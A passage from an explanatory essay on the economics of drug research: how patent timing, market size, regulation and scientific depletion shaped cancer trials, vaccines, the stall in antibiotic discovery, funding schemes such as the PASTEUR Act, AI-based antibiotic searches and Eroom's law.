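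Their estimate and that of Acemoglu and Linn also cover different periods and countries, so neither replaces the other. In most of the earlier studies that Dubois and colleagues review, the number of new drugs rises by about 0.5 percent when the market grows by 1 percent. Acemoglu and Linn infer that companies respond to expected changes in demand 10 to 20 years ahead, so research may fall well before sales do. An analyst who looks for an incentive problem only after sales fall may therefore mistake the order of events.

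### Long trials and rare diseases

A long clinical trial can use up much of a drug's patent term, reducing the company's reward for developing it. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, compare two prostate cancer trials. One tested a treatment for cancer that had spread through the body and took three years. The other tested a treatment for cancer still confined to the prostate, whose patients usually live much longer, and took 18 years. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file long before a drug goes on sale. If a company filed on the day the trial began, the first drug would have 17 years of protection left at the end of the trial and the second only two. American law can restore up to five years, which would still leave the second drug with at most seven.

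Budish and colleagues matched American cancer registry data to a list of trials from 1973 to 2011. They found nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread, which had a five-year survival rate of about 10 percent, and just over 6,000 for cancers still confined to one place, which had a survival rate of about 70 percent. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

Budish and colleagues tested whether early cancers have fewer trials because scientists have fewer good ideas for treating them. They looked at leukaemia and lymphoma, two kinds of blood cancer for which trial length depends much less on how long patients live, because researchers can often use changes in blood cell counts as early evidence that a drug works. Among these cancers, patients with better survival prospects did not have fewer trials. Blood cancers may well be easier to study than solid tumours, but that alone wouldn't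 explain the result. For a shortage of ideas to explain it, good ideas would have to be scarce for long-surviving patients with solid tumours but plentiful for those with blood cancers. Williams (2019), in *What inventions are we missing?*, concludes that researchers would pursue existing scientific opportunities if the delays were shorter.

Survival gains followed the same pattern. According to the American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015), survival improved between 1973 and 2003 for both the more and the less deadly blood cancers, but among other cancers it improved mostly for the deadliest.

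Public funders also favour quick trials, since patients benefit from them sooner, but private companies favour them more strongly. When five-year survival was 10 percentage points higher, there were 8.6 percent fewer publicly funded trials and about 13 percent fewer private ones, according to The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters. The think tank IFP cites an estimate from the same research that each year cut from the delay would raise research investment by 7 to 23 percent. Budish and colleagues can't tell how much of the private shortfall comes from patent time lost during trials and how much from impatient managers. Longer patents would address only the first cause, while shorter trials would address both.

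The evidence that regulators require is an obstruction that reduces the reward for developing drugs for early cancer, as the hospital payment rule does for antibiotics. Demand is not what's missing, because patients with early cancer would gladly use better drugs.

The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 tried to increase the reward for developing drugs for rare diseases, which have too few buyers to be worth developing otherwise. It gives a company the exclusive right to sell such a drug in the United States for seven years. This period starts when the regulator approves the drug, so a long trial doesn't shorten it. Budish and colleagues suggest that protection starting at approval would also encourage research on other drugs that need long trials.

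Evidence on the Act's effects is less direct than that on cancer trials. Acemoglu and Linn report that Lichtenberg and Waldfogel found a relative fall in deaths among people with rare diseases after 1983, and linked it to the Act's incentives. Deaths matter more than trial counts, but they also depend on diagnosis and ordinary care. The Act also gave companies a tax credit for clinical testing, which lowered their costs, while exclusivity increased the reward for a successful drug. Even if the Act caused all the improvement, we could not tell from death rates which of these measures worked.

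### More trials or more discoveries?

Most of this evidence concerns trials and approvals, which come late in drug development. A bigger reward can lead companies to test compounds they already have without leading anyone to discover new ones. Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, looked for both effects in vaccine research.

Finkelstein studied three American policies that raised the expected profit on vaccines for six diseases or groups of diseases. In 1986 the government set up a fund to protect makers of certain childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 health officials recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme that covers older Americans, began to pay for flu vaccination. Finkelstein compared these vaccines with vaccines for 26 other diseases, which used much of the same technology but did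 not benefit from the policies.

Before the policies, companies started about 0.5 trials a year for each affected disease. Afterwards they started an additional 1.2 to 1.3 trials a year, relative to the comparison group. They spent about six cents more a year on research for every extra dollar of expected annual sales. Expectations mattered more than actual results. Medicare's decision seems to have raised flu vaccination rates very little, but companies had expected a larger effect and invested accordingly.

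The number of new trials began to increase after about a year, far too soon for anyone to have invented the vaccines in response. Almost all the early increase came from companies that already sold vaccines, and people in the industry told Finkelstein that companies routinely shelved projects with poor commercial prospects. These shelved projects are like the second and third in the five-project example, which became worth pursuing only when the prize rose. Approvals did not increase during the first six years, but after that each affected disease gained an extra 0.3 to 0.4 approved vaccines a year.

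Finkelstein found no clear increase in animal testing or in patents, even after allowing up to ten years for a response. But the patent data are compatible with either no response or a large one. The estimate was about 0.2 more company patents a year for each disease, compared with an average of 0.27 across all the diseases in the study. The margin of error ran from slightly below zero to more than 0.4. Finkelstein also warns that vaccine researchers patent relatively few of their successful results.

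The evidence from a larger change in the market is similar. In 2006 Medicare began to subsidise prescription drugs through a programme called Part D. Blume-Kohout and Sood, as described by Dubois and colleagues, found that each 1 percent increase in market size from Part D led to 2.8 percent more early-stage clinical trials. But Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021), in *Market Size and Research*, found no effect on biomedical research in the decade after Part D began. Trials seem to respond to the market quickly, while the science that supplies future drugs responds slowly or not at all. Governments and charities pay for much of that science and need not follow the market.

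The extra trials did not always produce something better. Existing hepatitis B vaccines were already about 95 percent effective, so Finkelstein considers the new research on them socially wasteful competition for the same customers. Flu vaccines had more room to improve. In 2003 the American regulator approved a nasal flu vaccine that was 85 percent effective in healthy adults, compared with 58 percent for the best earlier vaccine. Finkelstein attributes this approval to the Medicare policy by extrapolating beyond the study's data, so the link is plausible but not certain.

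People who design rewards for research disagree about what the vaccine results imply. *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines*, a critique of plans to promise money to successful vaccine developers, argues that such promises mostly lead companies to revive candidates they had already developed and shelved. Its example is a malaria vaccine that GSK had kept for 15 years until push funding, rather than a promised market, apparently got trials started. The critique goes too far when it says that only large companies respond, because Finkelstein found that companies without a vaccine on the market accounted for more of the increase after seven years. Those companies may have needed time to raise money for old projects, or they may have developed new ones, and the data don't show which. The difference also matters for antibiotic pull payments, because a reward can bring quick results only if someone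 already has a promising compound.

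## Antibiotics: what stopped discovery

For about 20 years after 1943, researchers found promising compounds by collecting soil, growing the microbes in it and testing whether anything the microbes released would kill bacteria in a dish. The best sources were actinomycetes, soil bacteria that make a great variety of chemicals, some lethal to other microbes. Nearly all the antibiotics doctors use today date from the 1940s to the 1960s or derive from compounds of that period. *Platforms for Antibiotic Discovery* (Lewis, 2013) credits soil actinomycetes with most of them.

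Soil screening had the advantage of testing extracts on living bacteria, so any extract that worked already contained something able to reach a vulnerable part of the cell. Researchers could identify that part later. Silver (2023), in *Challenges in Novel Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, notes that researchers found almost all antibiotic classes empirically.

The method became less productive because the same compounds kept turning up. Suppose one soil microbe in 100 makes a well-known antibiotic and one in 100,000 makes an unknown one. A laboratory must test about 100,000 microbes to find the unknown antibiotic, and it will find the known one about 1,000 times in the process. Each time, chemists must identify the compound before they can discard it. According to Lewis, these rediscoveries eventually made the search impractical.

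This is good evidence of idea depletion, because the method stayed much the same while each new class became harder to find. But it applies only to the microbes researchers were used to growing. *Bottlenecks of antibiotic research need to be addressed* (2016), from ReAct, an international network that works on antibiotic resistance, lists slow-growing microbes, marine bacteria and plants among the sources people could still search.

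### The discovery void

The "discovery void" since 1987 appears on a timeline that ReAct adapted from Silver's 2011 review. The void can include years in which chemists found compounds that kill bacteria, because a class appears on such a timeline only after one of its drugs has reached patients. It then appears under the year of its discovery, so gepotidacin would now appear under 2007.

An antibiotic class can appear decades later on a timeline of approvals than on a timeline of discoveries. Researchers discovered pleuromutilin, a compound from a fungus, around 1950, during the most productive years of antibiotic research, but the first drug of this class for people, retapamulin, reached the American market only in 2007.

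The research organisation One Health Trust (2008) dates antibiotic classes by when they became available, and counts 14 new ones over roughly three decades from the 1930s but only five since 1970. New classes continued to appear, but the rate fell from about one every two years to about one every eight.

Approvals of individual drugs fell more gradually, because companies kept modifying old classes long after they had stopped finding new ones. *Antibiotic Development is Dwindling*, from the American public health agency CDC, lists 16 new antibacterial agents for 1983 to 1987, ten for 1993 to 1997 and two for 2008 to 2012.

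### Nearly 200 screening campaigns

In 1995 scientists published the first complete genome of a bacterium, and drug companies thought it would restart discovery. They could now search for genes that bacteria need to survive, make the protein each gene encodes, and use robots to test a large collection of chemicals against that protein, a step called high-throughput screening. Several companies moved back into antibacterial research to try this approach, according to *Drugs for bad bugs* (Payne, Gwynn and colleagues, 2007), an account of the work at GSK. Over seven years, GSK evaluated more than 300 genes and ran 70 screening campaigns.

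The 70 campaigns produced five *leads*, compounds good enough to justify the work of turning them into drugs. Vallance (2014), then GSK's head of research, compared this 7 percent success rate with Pfizer's four leads from 62 campaigns and with an industry average of 80 percent across all kinds of drugs, which would have given GSK 56 leads.

That comparison probably overstates the gap. ReAct describes the 80 percent as the share of *hits* that become leads, where a hit is any compound that binds to the protein. Some campaigns against other diseases find no hits, so the share of campaigns that produce a lead should be lower. But even 40 percent would be more than five times GSK's rate.

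Pompliano (2007), who had helped write the GSK paper and was by then at Merck, reached a similar conclusion about the whole industry in *Antibacterial discovery*. Despite heavy investment, genome sequencing had not yet put a single novel antibacterial drug into the industry's pipeline.

AstraZeneca ran another 65 campaigns, according to AMR.Solutions (2024), a newsletter on antibiotic development. Tommasi, Brown and colleagues (2015) describe the company's experience in *ESKAPEing the labyrinth of antibacterial discovery*. They acknowledge that incentives for developing antibiotics were improving, but say that major scientific problems remained, such as getting compounds into bacteria. The three companies ran 197 campaigns between them, so it's hard to blame the poor results on one badly managed laboratory.

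### Why a compound can hit its target and still fail

Bacteria fall into two large groups, named after a stain that colours them differently. Gram-positive bacteria, such as the staphylococci that cause many skin infections, have one membrane. Gram-negative bacteria, such as *E. coli*, have a second membrane that makes them much harder to kill with drugs.

Channels in the outer membrane mostly let through small, charged molecules that dissolve well in water, while the inner membrane mostly lets through uncharged molecules that dissolve well in fat. A compound that crosses one easily therefore tends to get stuck at the other.

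Silver offers a tentative profile of the compounds that can diffuse through both membranes of Gram-negative bacteria. They have a molecular weight below 500, carry either no charge or a single negative one, and are only moderately greasy, dissolving between 0.1 and 100 times as well in an oily solvent as in water. Silver stresses that chemists still have no general rules for getting compounds into these bacteria, and that finding them would require data on many more kinds of compound.

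Gram-negative bacteria can also expel compounds that do get in. They have proteins called efflux pumps, and a single kind of pump can remove many unrelated compounds. Suppose a compound blocks its target at a concentration of one unit, but the membranes and pumps keep the concentration inside the bacterium at 1 percent of the level outside. A doctor would then have to maintain 100 units around the bacteria, which might poison the patient. ReAct suggests that this kind of toxicity may explain why so few antibacterial hits become leads.

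GSK screened mostly against isolated enzymes, so it chose compounds without knowing whether they could enter a living cell. Soil screening had tested for entry automatically. Pfizer used both enzyme tests and tests on whole bacteria, but its success rate was no better than GSK's. The chemical collections may have been a bigger problem than the tests. ReAct reports that the compounds in them share hardly any chemical properties with the antibiotics on the market.

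Resistance can also defeat a compound that gets into the cell. Silver describes a GSK drug candidate, GSK052, that blocked a single enzyme that bacteria need to make proteins. It worked well against Gram-negative bacteria in the laboratory, where only about one cell in 100 million was resistant. But an infection of ten billion bacteria would contain about 100 resistant cells before the patient took the first dose. In a trial for complicated urinary infections, resistant bacteria appeared in four of 14 patients after one day of treatment. Their resistance had risen more than 1,000-fold, and they grew well. GSK stopped the trial in February 2011.

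Silver thinks the company should have seen this coming, because nearly all successful antibiotics that are used alone have more than one target. Penicillin and its relatives block several enzymes. Tetracyclines attack a structure that bacteria build from several copies of the same gene, so a mutation in one copy does little to protect them. Doctors mostly use single-target drugs in combinations, on the skin or for urinary infections. If one cell in 100 million can resist an attack on one target, and resistance to a second attack is equally rare and independent, only one cell in ten million billion resists both.

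If Silver is right, the genome programmes were wrong to search for individual essential genes, because bacteria can easily mutate to escape a drug aimed at the product of one gene. Gepotidacin fits the hypothesis, since it blocks two enzymes and, as Burnett explains, bacteria need mutations in both to resist it.

Bacterial membranes, pumps and mutations were not new obstacles in 1995. They existed when soil screening was most productive, but soil microbes had already evolved compounds that could overcome them. Once chemists had used up the accessible compounds, they had to find their own ways to overcome these obstacles. The old method failed because its accessible supply ran out, while the failure of its replacement had more to do with how hard the problem had always been.

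Some of the difficulty may have been avoidable. Silver complains that companies adopted one new technology after another without working out why discovery had slowed, and that some stopped screening natural products because the broths in which microbes grow didn't suit their screening robots. Silver recommends reviving that work and building chemical collections suited to use against bacteria. If those changes restored productivity, the stall would have been partly due to poor choices rather than a lack of findable compounds.

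### Selling a drug that doctors keep in reserve

A patient usually takes an antibiotic for a few days, whereas someone with diabetes may take a drug for decades. Keeping a new antibiotic in reserve postpones its sales, and Burnett points out that the patent may have expired by the time doctors need the drug widely, so other companies can sell cheap copies. If doctors prescribe it freely from the start, bacteria become resistant and sales decline. *Integrating bacterial molecular genetics with chemical biology for renewed antibacterial drug discovery* (2024) puts the typical time in use before doctors detect resistance at about 15 years, so resistance can arrive before the patent expires.

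These modest sales have to cover a large development cost. Burnett cites an estimate of $2.6 billion for a new class, from the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. ASPE gives a median of $1.5 billion for new antimicrobials in general, most of which belong to old classes.

Investors often summarise a project by its *net present value*, its expected income minus its expected cost after discounting. ASPE estimated the private net present value of antibacterial drugs, and even the highest estimate was below $40 million. A company with a limited number of chemists will assign them to a cancer drug instead if it expects to gain $200 million from it.

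Achaogen went bankrupt in 2019 even though its drug, plazomicin, already had approval. Plazomicin is an aminoglycoside, from the same old class as streptomycin, so Achaogen had shown that chemists could still improve a known class. That is easier than finding a new one, which GSK's screening campaigns had failed to do.

Approval also brought new costs. Achaogen needed a sales operation and access to foreign markets, and regulators commonly require further trials in children after they approve a drug for adults. Companies usually pay for this out of early sales, but plazomicin's were tiny. Even at ten times that level for a decade, sales would have totalled $160 million, less than a third of the funding the company had received. Jeremy Farrar, a former director of the Wellcome Trust, which had invested in Achaogen, said the message from the collapse was that "there is no viable route to commercial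 success for new antibiotics".

A large company can also decide that an antibiotic isn't worth selling, without going bankrupt. Merck has stopped selling Recarbrio in the United States, where it was approved in 2019. The drug combines an older antibiotic with a compound that disables a bacterial defence. Merck had also completed the trials in children, which small companies rarely do. CIDRAP's *Merck pulls antibiotic from US market* quotes Henry Skinner, who runs the AMR Action Fund, an investor in antibiotic companies. He blames a market in which new drugs "sit on the shelf for long periods".

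Brad Spellberg, chief medical officer of a Los Angeles hospital, told CIDRAP that Recarbrio hardly differed from several other drugs on the market and "was never going to be used". Doctors do hold new antibiotics back, but they have even less reason to use one that resembles what they already have. Scientific failure can therefore weaken the financial incentive, because companies that can't find new classes compete to sell similar versions of old ones to the same few patients. We can't tell from the low sales of those versions how much a new class would earn.

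### Which problem came first

Soil screening declined well before the genome programmes began. Whether the discovery void began in 1984 or 1987, in the years just before 1995 nobody found a new class of antibiotic that would soon reach patients. Companies then paid for the genome programmes, which failed, and by Silver's dating the large companies began to leave the field only around 2000. Low rewards can't explain why GSK found only five leads between 1995 and 2001, because GSK paid for the search.

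Payne and colleagues write that companies moved back into the field after 1995, so some must have left or cut back earlier. The market may have contributed to that first retreat. But companies came back because they thought a new tool had improved their chances, and many left again when it hadn't. Under the investment rule, we would expect this even if the prize stayed the same.

The financial reward could also have influenced what companies looked for. A company that needs large sales will prefer a drug that kills many species of bacteria, because doctors can prescribe it before they know which one a patient has. Such a drug usually has to work on Gram-negative bacteria, which are the hardest for drugs to enter. Under a different system of payment, companies might have accepted drugs for a single species, and some of the discarded compounds might have been good enough.

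Low success rates and low sales also compound each other. If a screening campaign costs $1 million, a lead costs $14 million at GSK's success rate in antibiotics, about 11 times as much as the $1.25 million it costs at the industry average. By ASPE's figures, the median new cancer drug sold nearly ten times as much in its first nine quarters as the median antimicrobial. The combined disadvantage is much smaller than 11 times ten, because screening is only a small part of a drug's total cost. But a company comparing the two fields around 2001 would have seen both worse odds and lower sales in antibiotics, when it might have tolerated either one alone.

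Discovery of new antibiotic classes stopped mainly because the soil method was exhausted and its replacements didn't work. Companies then gave up on the problem rather than spend another 20 years on it, partly because they expected so little return from success. Burnett's case against the market is strong on why companies gave up, but it doesn't explain why discovery stopped.

### What the departures cost

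More than 25 companies have dropped antibiotic research since the 1980s, according to the review *Antibiotic Discovery and Resistance*. This left the work to universities and small companies, which had less experience with it. Nature (2025) reports that 148 groups worldwide have antibacterial projects at the preclinical stage, before trials in people, and that 90 percent of the companies involved are small.

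These groups have few people to learn from. Hoffman (2020), in *Antibacterial Discovery*, doubts that anyone working today knows a person who took a new class from the laboratory to patients, and thinks the field has learned little from its failures. This slightly overstates the problem, since GSK and AstraZeneca published detailed accounts of what went wrong, and the people who developed gepotidacin have since taken a new class to market. But published accounts don't replace a colleague who can look at a compound and warn that resistance will appear within a day.

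Universities also reward different work. Academic researchers need to publish novel findings, as ReAct points out, whereas turning a lead into a drug takes years of repetitive testing that top journals have little interest in. Companies may also have to keep recent results unpublished to protect a patent. A university group can therefore do well by finding a promising compound and moving on to the next one. This institutional obstruction hardly mattered while large companies were there to take over the compounds.

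Gepotidacin is the best example of what an intact team can do. Burnett credits its success partly to GSK's decision to keep its antibiotic researchers while competitors let theirs go. GSK's team discovered it six years after the 70 failed campaigns had ended. The American government then contributed funding for its development, including $200 million from BARDA, which funds medicines for public health emergencies. We can't tell from one success how many other companies would have found something if they had stayed, and AstraZeneca also kept looking for years. But gepotidacin does suggest that productivity fell further when companies closed their laboratories. If so, restoring the old reward today would produce fewer discoveries than it once did, at least at first.

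### Paying for research and paying for results

Governments and charities have tried push money for longer than pull money. CARB-X, a partnership that funds early antibiotic research, is one of the largest push schemes, and GARDP, a non-profit developer, also receives public and charitable money. In its most recent global count, the World Health Organization found 90 antibacterial products in clinical trials in 2025, down from 97 in 2023, according to CIDRAP's *Reports identify weakness in global pipeline for new antibiotics, diagnostics*. Fifty of the 90 are traditional antibiotics, and the rest are alternatives such as antibodies and viruses that attack bacteria.

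The fall from 97 to 90 may mean very little, because part of it comes from a change in what the WHO counted. According to Nature, the number dropped after the WHO ruled that some of the products weren't innovative. *Pipeline Review of Traditional Small Molecule Antibacterial Medicines* (2026), which used a commercial database, found 76 traditional antibacterials in active development as of June 2026. The higher figure doesn't show a recovery from the WHO's 50, because the review used a different source and different rules.

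The quality of the pipeline is more worrying. ESCMID, the European society for clinical microbiology, notes that only 15 of the WHO's 90 products are innovative and only five target the most dangerous resistant bacteria. The preclinical pipeline looks better. Nature reports 232 preclinical programmes, and Silver estimated in 2022 that more than 40 percent of preclinical projects involved a new class, mechanism or target. Yet the drugs in human trials were mostly derivatives of established classes. Push money seems able to start many projects, but few of the novel ones get far. That could be because they don't work or because nobody will pay for the trials.

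Large companies have continued to cut back. Their candidates fell from 92 to 60 between 2021 and 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Report highlights 'spots of progress' in a challenging landscape for new antibiotics*. This is the drop of more than a third that Peseckytė reported. The same assessment also covered smaller companies, and Peseckytė describes just seven of its 78 projects as particularly promising.

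Pull schemes are newer, and most are too small or too recent to test whether a larger reward revives discovery. An early American attempt, the GAIN Act of 2012, gave makers of certain new antibiotics a longer period without generic competition. Pharmaceutical Technology (2018), a trade publication, reports that approvals of novel antibiotics averaged 0.8 a year from 2000 to 2012 and 1.8 a year afterwards. The law can't have caused the discovery of many of those drugs, because development takes too long. At most it helped companies finish developing drugs they had already started on, as Finkelstein found with vaccines.

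The UK has gone further by separating payment from the number of doses used. In 2022 the National Health Service agreed to pay two companies £10 million a year for ten years for access to their new antibiotics. Even if each company receives the full amount, £100 million over a decade covers only a small part of the cost of a new drug, so other countries need to join in. The agreements also paid for drugs that already existed. According to Marshall (2026), in *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027*, the government announced in a report of 4 December 2026 that subscription contracts under a wider scheme would start in 2027.

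In the United States, the PASTEUR Act would pay companies between $75 million and $300 million a year for access to important new antimicrobials. If payments lasted ten years and a company discounted them at 10 percent a year, they would be worth between about $460 million and $1.8 billion at launch. Only payments near the top of that range would cover ASPE's median development cost of $1.5 billion without other sales. The size of the payment would depend on how innovative and useful the drug is, so the bill would give companies more reason to look for new classes than to develop more drugs like Recarbrio.

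Congress has not passed the PASTEUR Act. Members first introduced the bill in 2020, and ContagionLive (2026), an infectious disease news site, reported its fourth introduction in February 2026. Until then, it had never received a floor vote in either chamber, according to CIDRAP's *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress to boost antibiotic development*. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

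The Stop Superbugs Act, a more modest American bill, addresses an input shortage. It would authorise a research network to help with trials of new antibiotics, including by recruiting patients quickly, according to CIDRAP's *Lawmakers seek to boost new antibiotic development*. This could lower costs for a company that already has a good compound, but it wouldn't help anyone discover one.

The European Union agreed on another kind of reward in late 2025. A company that registers a priority antimicrobial can receive an extra 12 months of market exclusivity for a different, more profitable drug. If that extra year is worth €500 million, the company earns that amount without selling any more of the antibiotic. Patients and health services pay for it because they wait longer for cheap copies of the other drug.

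None of these schemes can yet settle the argument between Lowe and Burnett, because new drugs take so long to arrive. Better early evidence would be whether experienced companies reopen their discovery laboratories, and whether those laboratories get more leads per campaign than GSK did.

### Has AI solved discovery?

Burnett thinks the scientific problem has largely gone away. He quotes an unpublished interview in which César de la Fuente, a University of Pennsylvania professor who uses AI to search for antibiotics, called the discovery problem "essentially solved". De la Fuente knows the subject well but has a commercial interest in it, since he co-founded Peptaris, according to the disclosures for de la Fuente (2025), *AI for antibiotic discovery*.

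The search for antibiotic candidates has become faster. De la Fuente's laboratory built an AI model that looks for antibiotic molecules in biological data from living and extinct organisms. The University of Pennsylvania's engineering school describes a search of more than ten million molecules that found thousands of candidates in a few hours. De la Fuente says traditional methods take around six years to produce new preclinical candidates. Many of the AI model's candidates showed promise in animals.

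Other AI systems design molecules that may never have existed. SyntheMol-RL can explore up to 46 billion possible compounds and excludes from the start those that chemists would struggle to make. Parolari (2026) reports in *Encontrar un nuevo antibiótico puede llevar años* that one of its designs curbed an infection in mice caused by MRSA, a resistant staphylococcus. MRSA is a serious threat to patients, but it is Gram-positive and has no outer membrane, so the experiment doesn't show that the compound could cross the outer membrane that stopped so many earlier ones.

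There is good reason to expect more from AI than from the genome programmes, which tested collections of synthetic compounds poorly suited to killing bacteria. An AI system can search far beyond those collections. If researchers train it on experiments with whole bacteria, it can also learn which molecules get into bacteria and kill them, even when nobody knows the rules. That would restore the main advantage of soil screening, with many more compounds to search.

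But thousands of molecules that kill bacteria are useful only if someone can tell which few are safe and effective in people. Colistin, for example, kills Gram-negative bacteria very well, but doctors had largely stopped using it by the 1970s because it damages the kidneys and nerves. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 would make a good drug, and testing each one costs $2 million. Testing them at random would cost an average of $2 billion per drug, even if the AI search were free. AI models may also learn to predict toxicity and resistance, which would reduce that cost, but success in mice is not enough to show that they can.

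The reports of these results describe tests in animals, not patients. Agencia SINC's *Resucitar moléculas de la Prehistoria contra las superbacterias*, a Spanish news feature from September 2026, still describes turning such finds into medicines as the great challenge. It is too early to fault AI for not yet producing medicines, because a compound discovered in 2025 would reach the market in 2043 if it took as long as gepotidacin did.

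De la Fuente's claim is therefore plausible if discovery means finding compounds that work in a dish or a mouse, but unproven if it means finding drugs. Human trials of AI-designed compounds against Gram-negative bacteria would be the most useful test, because the older methods did worst against those bacteria. If the compounds succeed, their developers will face Achaogen's problem. They will have spent less on finding the drug, but will still have to pay for large trials and sell it to hospitals that have good reasons to use it rarely.

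## Why drug research became less productive

Drug research as a whole also became less productive, even though doctors deliberately hold back few medicines other than antibiotics and successful drugs earned a great deal of money. From 1950 to 2010, the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research spending halved about every nine years. Jack Scannell and three colleagues named this trend *Eroom's law* in 2012. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, because the trend runs opposite to Moore's law, which describes the growth in transistors per chip.

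Their paper put the total fall at about 80-fold. *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, a later chapter by Scannell for the OECD, puts it at roughly a hundredfold, equivalent to halving every nine years for 60 years. The number of new drugs didn't fall. The FDA approved about 20 to 30 in most years until around 2010, because companies spent far more on each one. Like chipmaking, drug research as a whole made up for falling productivity with more effort, so it did not stall as antibiotics did.

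The ratio of new drugs to research spending counts each drug once, whether it transforms the treatment of a common disease or adds almost nothing, and ignores new uses for old drugs. It also treats an approval today as equal to one in the 1960s, when companies had to prove less. The spending figure omits the public and university research that companies draw on, and it is adjusted for general inflation but not for the rising pay of scientists. If a researcher's real pay tripled over the period, a hundredfold fall in drugs per dollar would be about a 33-fold fall in drugs per researcher. Healthy years of life gained would be a better measure of results, but Scannell thinks nobody can measure them precisely, because doctors may take decades to learn how best to use a drug. These corrections could change the size of the decline considerably but are unlikely to remove it.

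### Four proposed causes

The 2012 paper called one cause the "better than the Beatles" problem. If listeners never tired of the Beatles and could get the old records for almost nothing, new bands would struggle, however good they were. New drugs face similar competition from older ones whose patents have expired. Generic copies work just as well as the originals and often settle at about 10 percent of the original price. Their share of American prescriptions has risen from about a third in 1994 to over 90 percent now.

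Competition from cheap generics is mainly an incentive problem, but it can look just like a shortage of ideas. Suppose the effects of possible blood pressure drugs follow a bell curve, and one compound in 100 is good enough to sell. If generics raise the required effect by one standard deviation, only about one in 2,300 is good enough. Finding a compound that lowers blood pressure is as easy as ever, but a company now has to search through 23 times as many compounds to find one it can sell, so each success costs more.

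In the National Academies' *A Conversation with Dr. Jack Scannell, CEO of Etheros Pharmaceuticals Corp*, Scannell compares drugs with oil. People burned each barrel they extracted, so it did not lower the value of the oil still in the ground. A good blood pressure drug stays in use, and once several have lost their patents, an undiscovered one is worth almost nothing. Companies then move to diseases with few good generics. Earlier researchers tended to fail on those diseases, so falling rewards in one field push researchers into another where discoveries are harder to make.

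Regulators have also become more cautious. In 1962 Congress tightened the law on drug approval after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects. Later scandals led to further requirements, which regulators rarely removed. This is an institutional obstruction, but it also gives the public safer drugs and better evidence, which a count of approvals doesn't measure. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Lubroth asked whether the four causes still hold, and Scannell said he would now rename this one because regulators probably reflect what society will tolerate.

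The rules changed how drug research was done as well as what it cost. In the 1950s, researchers could try a compound on patients quickly and with little supervision, often at serious risk to the patients. This was productive because the experiments were short and because, as Scannell puts it, "humans are very good models of humans". After society rightly stopped this practice, researchers had to rely more on animals and cell cultures, which are often worse at predicting what a drug will do in a patient.

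Companies also had a habit of responding to problems by adding money and staff. Research had paid well for decades, and a large budget was a sign of status. In the early 1960s, the industry's net income was about twice its research spending, but today its research spending exceeds its net income. Some of the growth in spending is a normal response to larger potential profits. The rest would be an institutional failing if managers kept adding people who contributed little. When returns fall, a company that bases its spending on potential profits should cut back, but habit may prevent it from doing so. Returns began to fall around 2000, and Scannell thinks the habit has probably weakened since.

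The fourth cause is a bias towards brute force. Companies overestimated how much molecular biology and the rapid testing of huge chemical collections would improve a drug's chances in patients. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, cite an estimate that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. Yet drug candidates became more likely to fail in clinical trials than they were in the 1970s. Where companies did not use better methods that were available, as some did not in antibiotics, the fault was institutional.

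### Better tools, worse results

A company can't test every compound in people, so it relies on laboratory models, such as diseased mice, cell cultures or computer simulations. A model has high *predictive validity* if it ranks compounds in nearly the same order as tests in patients would. Scannell and Bosley measure this by the correlation between compounds' scores in the model and their results in patients. A correlation of 1 means the model ranks compounds perfectly, and 0 means its ranking is no better than chance.

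In the simplest version of their analysis, laboratory scores and results in patients both follow a bell curve. The company picks compounds that score above a cut-off in the laboratory, and a pick succeeds if its result in patients is also above a cut-off. If the company tests more compounds, it can take the best one in 100,000 instead of the best one in 10,000.

The table applies this analysis to an imaginary disease for which one compound in 100 would succeed in patients.

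| Correlation with results in patients | Compounds tested for each one chosen | Chance that the chosen compound succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10,000 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 100,000 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 10 million | 10% |
| 0.3 | 10,000 | 12% |
| 0.6 | 10,000 | 52% |
| 0.6 | 100,000 | 67% |

When a model's scores have a correlation of 0.2 with actual results, testing a thousand times as many compounds raises the chance of success from 6 to 10 percent. Improving the correlation to 0.3 raises it from 6 to 12 percent without any extra tests. When a model is poor, the compounds with the highest scores are mostly those that happen to suit the model, so a longer search mainly finds more of them. Extra testing helps much more when the model is good: ten times as many tests add 15 percentage points at a correlation of 0.6, compared with about one point at 0.2.

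Scannell and Bosley found that, over much of the range they examined, raising a model's correlation by 0.1 improved the choice of compounds more than testing ten times as much. In some cases it could offset a hundredfold change in testing, though the advantage of a better model isn't always this large. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would consider a 0.1 difference trivial or undetectable.

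Adding more tests of the same poor quality doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, one compound in ten is good and each test passes the top tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good compound for every 14 the company screens. Three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, find one for every 70, and a larger share of the compounds that pass are bad. A second test can make the choice worse if it mostly repeats the first and poorly predicts how compounds work in patients.

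This explains how tools could improve while results got worse. Suppose a company used to test 10,000 compounds for each one it chose, using a model with a correlation of 0.3. It then buys robots that can test ten million but only work with a simpler model, which has a correlation of 0.2. The company's chance of success falls from 12 to 10 percent, even though it tests a thousand times as many compounds.

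Scannell and Bosley think the average validity of the models in use has fallen because good models fall out of use once they have led to effective drugs. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure led researchers to drugs that worked well in people. When those drugs became cheap generics, companies had little reason to use the models again. Researchers were left with diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, whose models rarely identify a good drug. These models stay in use because they don't lead to cures that would make them unnecessary.

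If this is right, the field has run out of good models rather than molecules. Chemists can make a practically unlimited number of compounds, and biologists know of many targets that no drug yet uses. A company could still use the good models to find another drug for high blood pressure, so they have run out only in the sense that using them stopped being profitable. It is hard to say whether depletion or incentives did more damage, since each led to the other.

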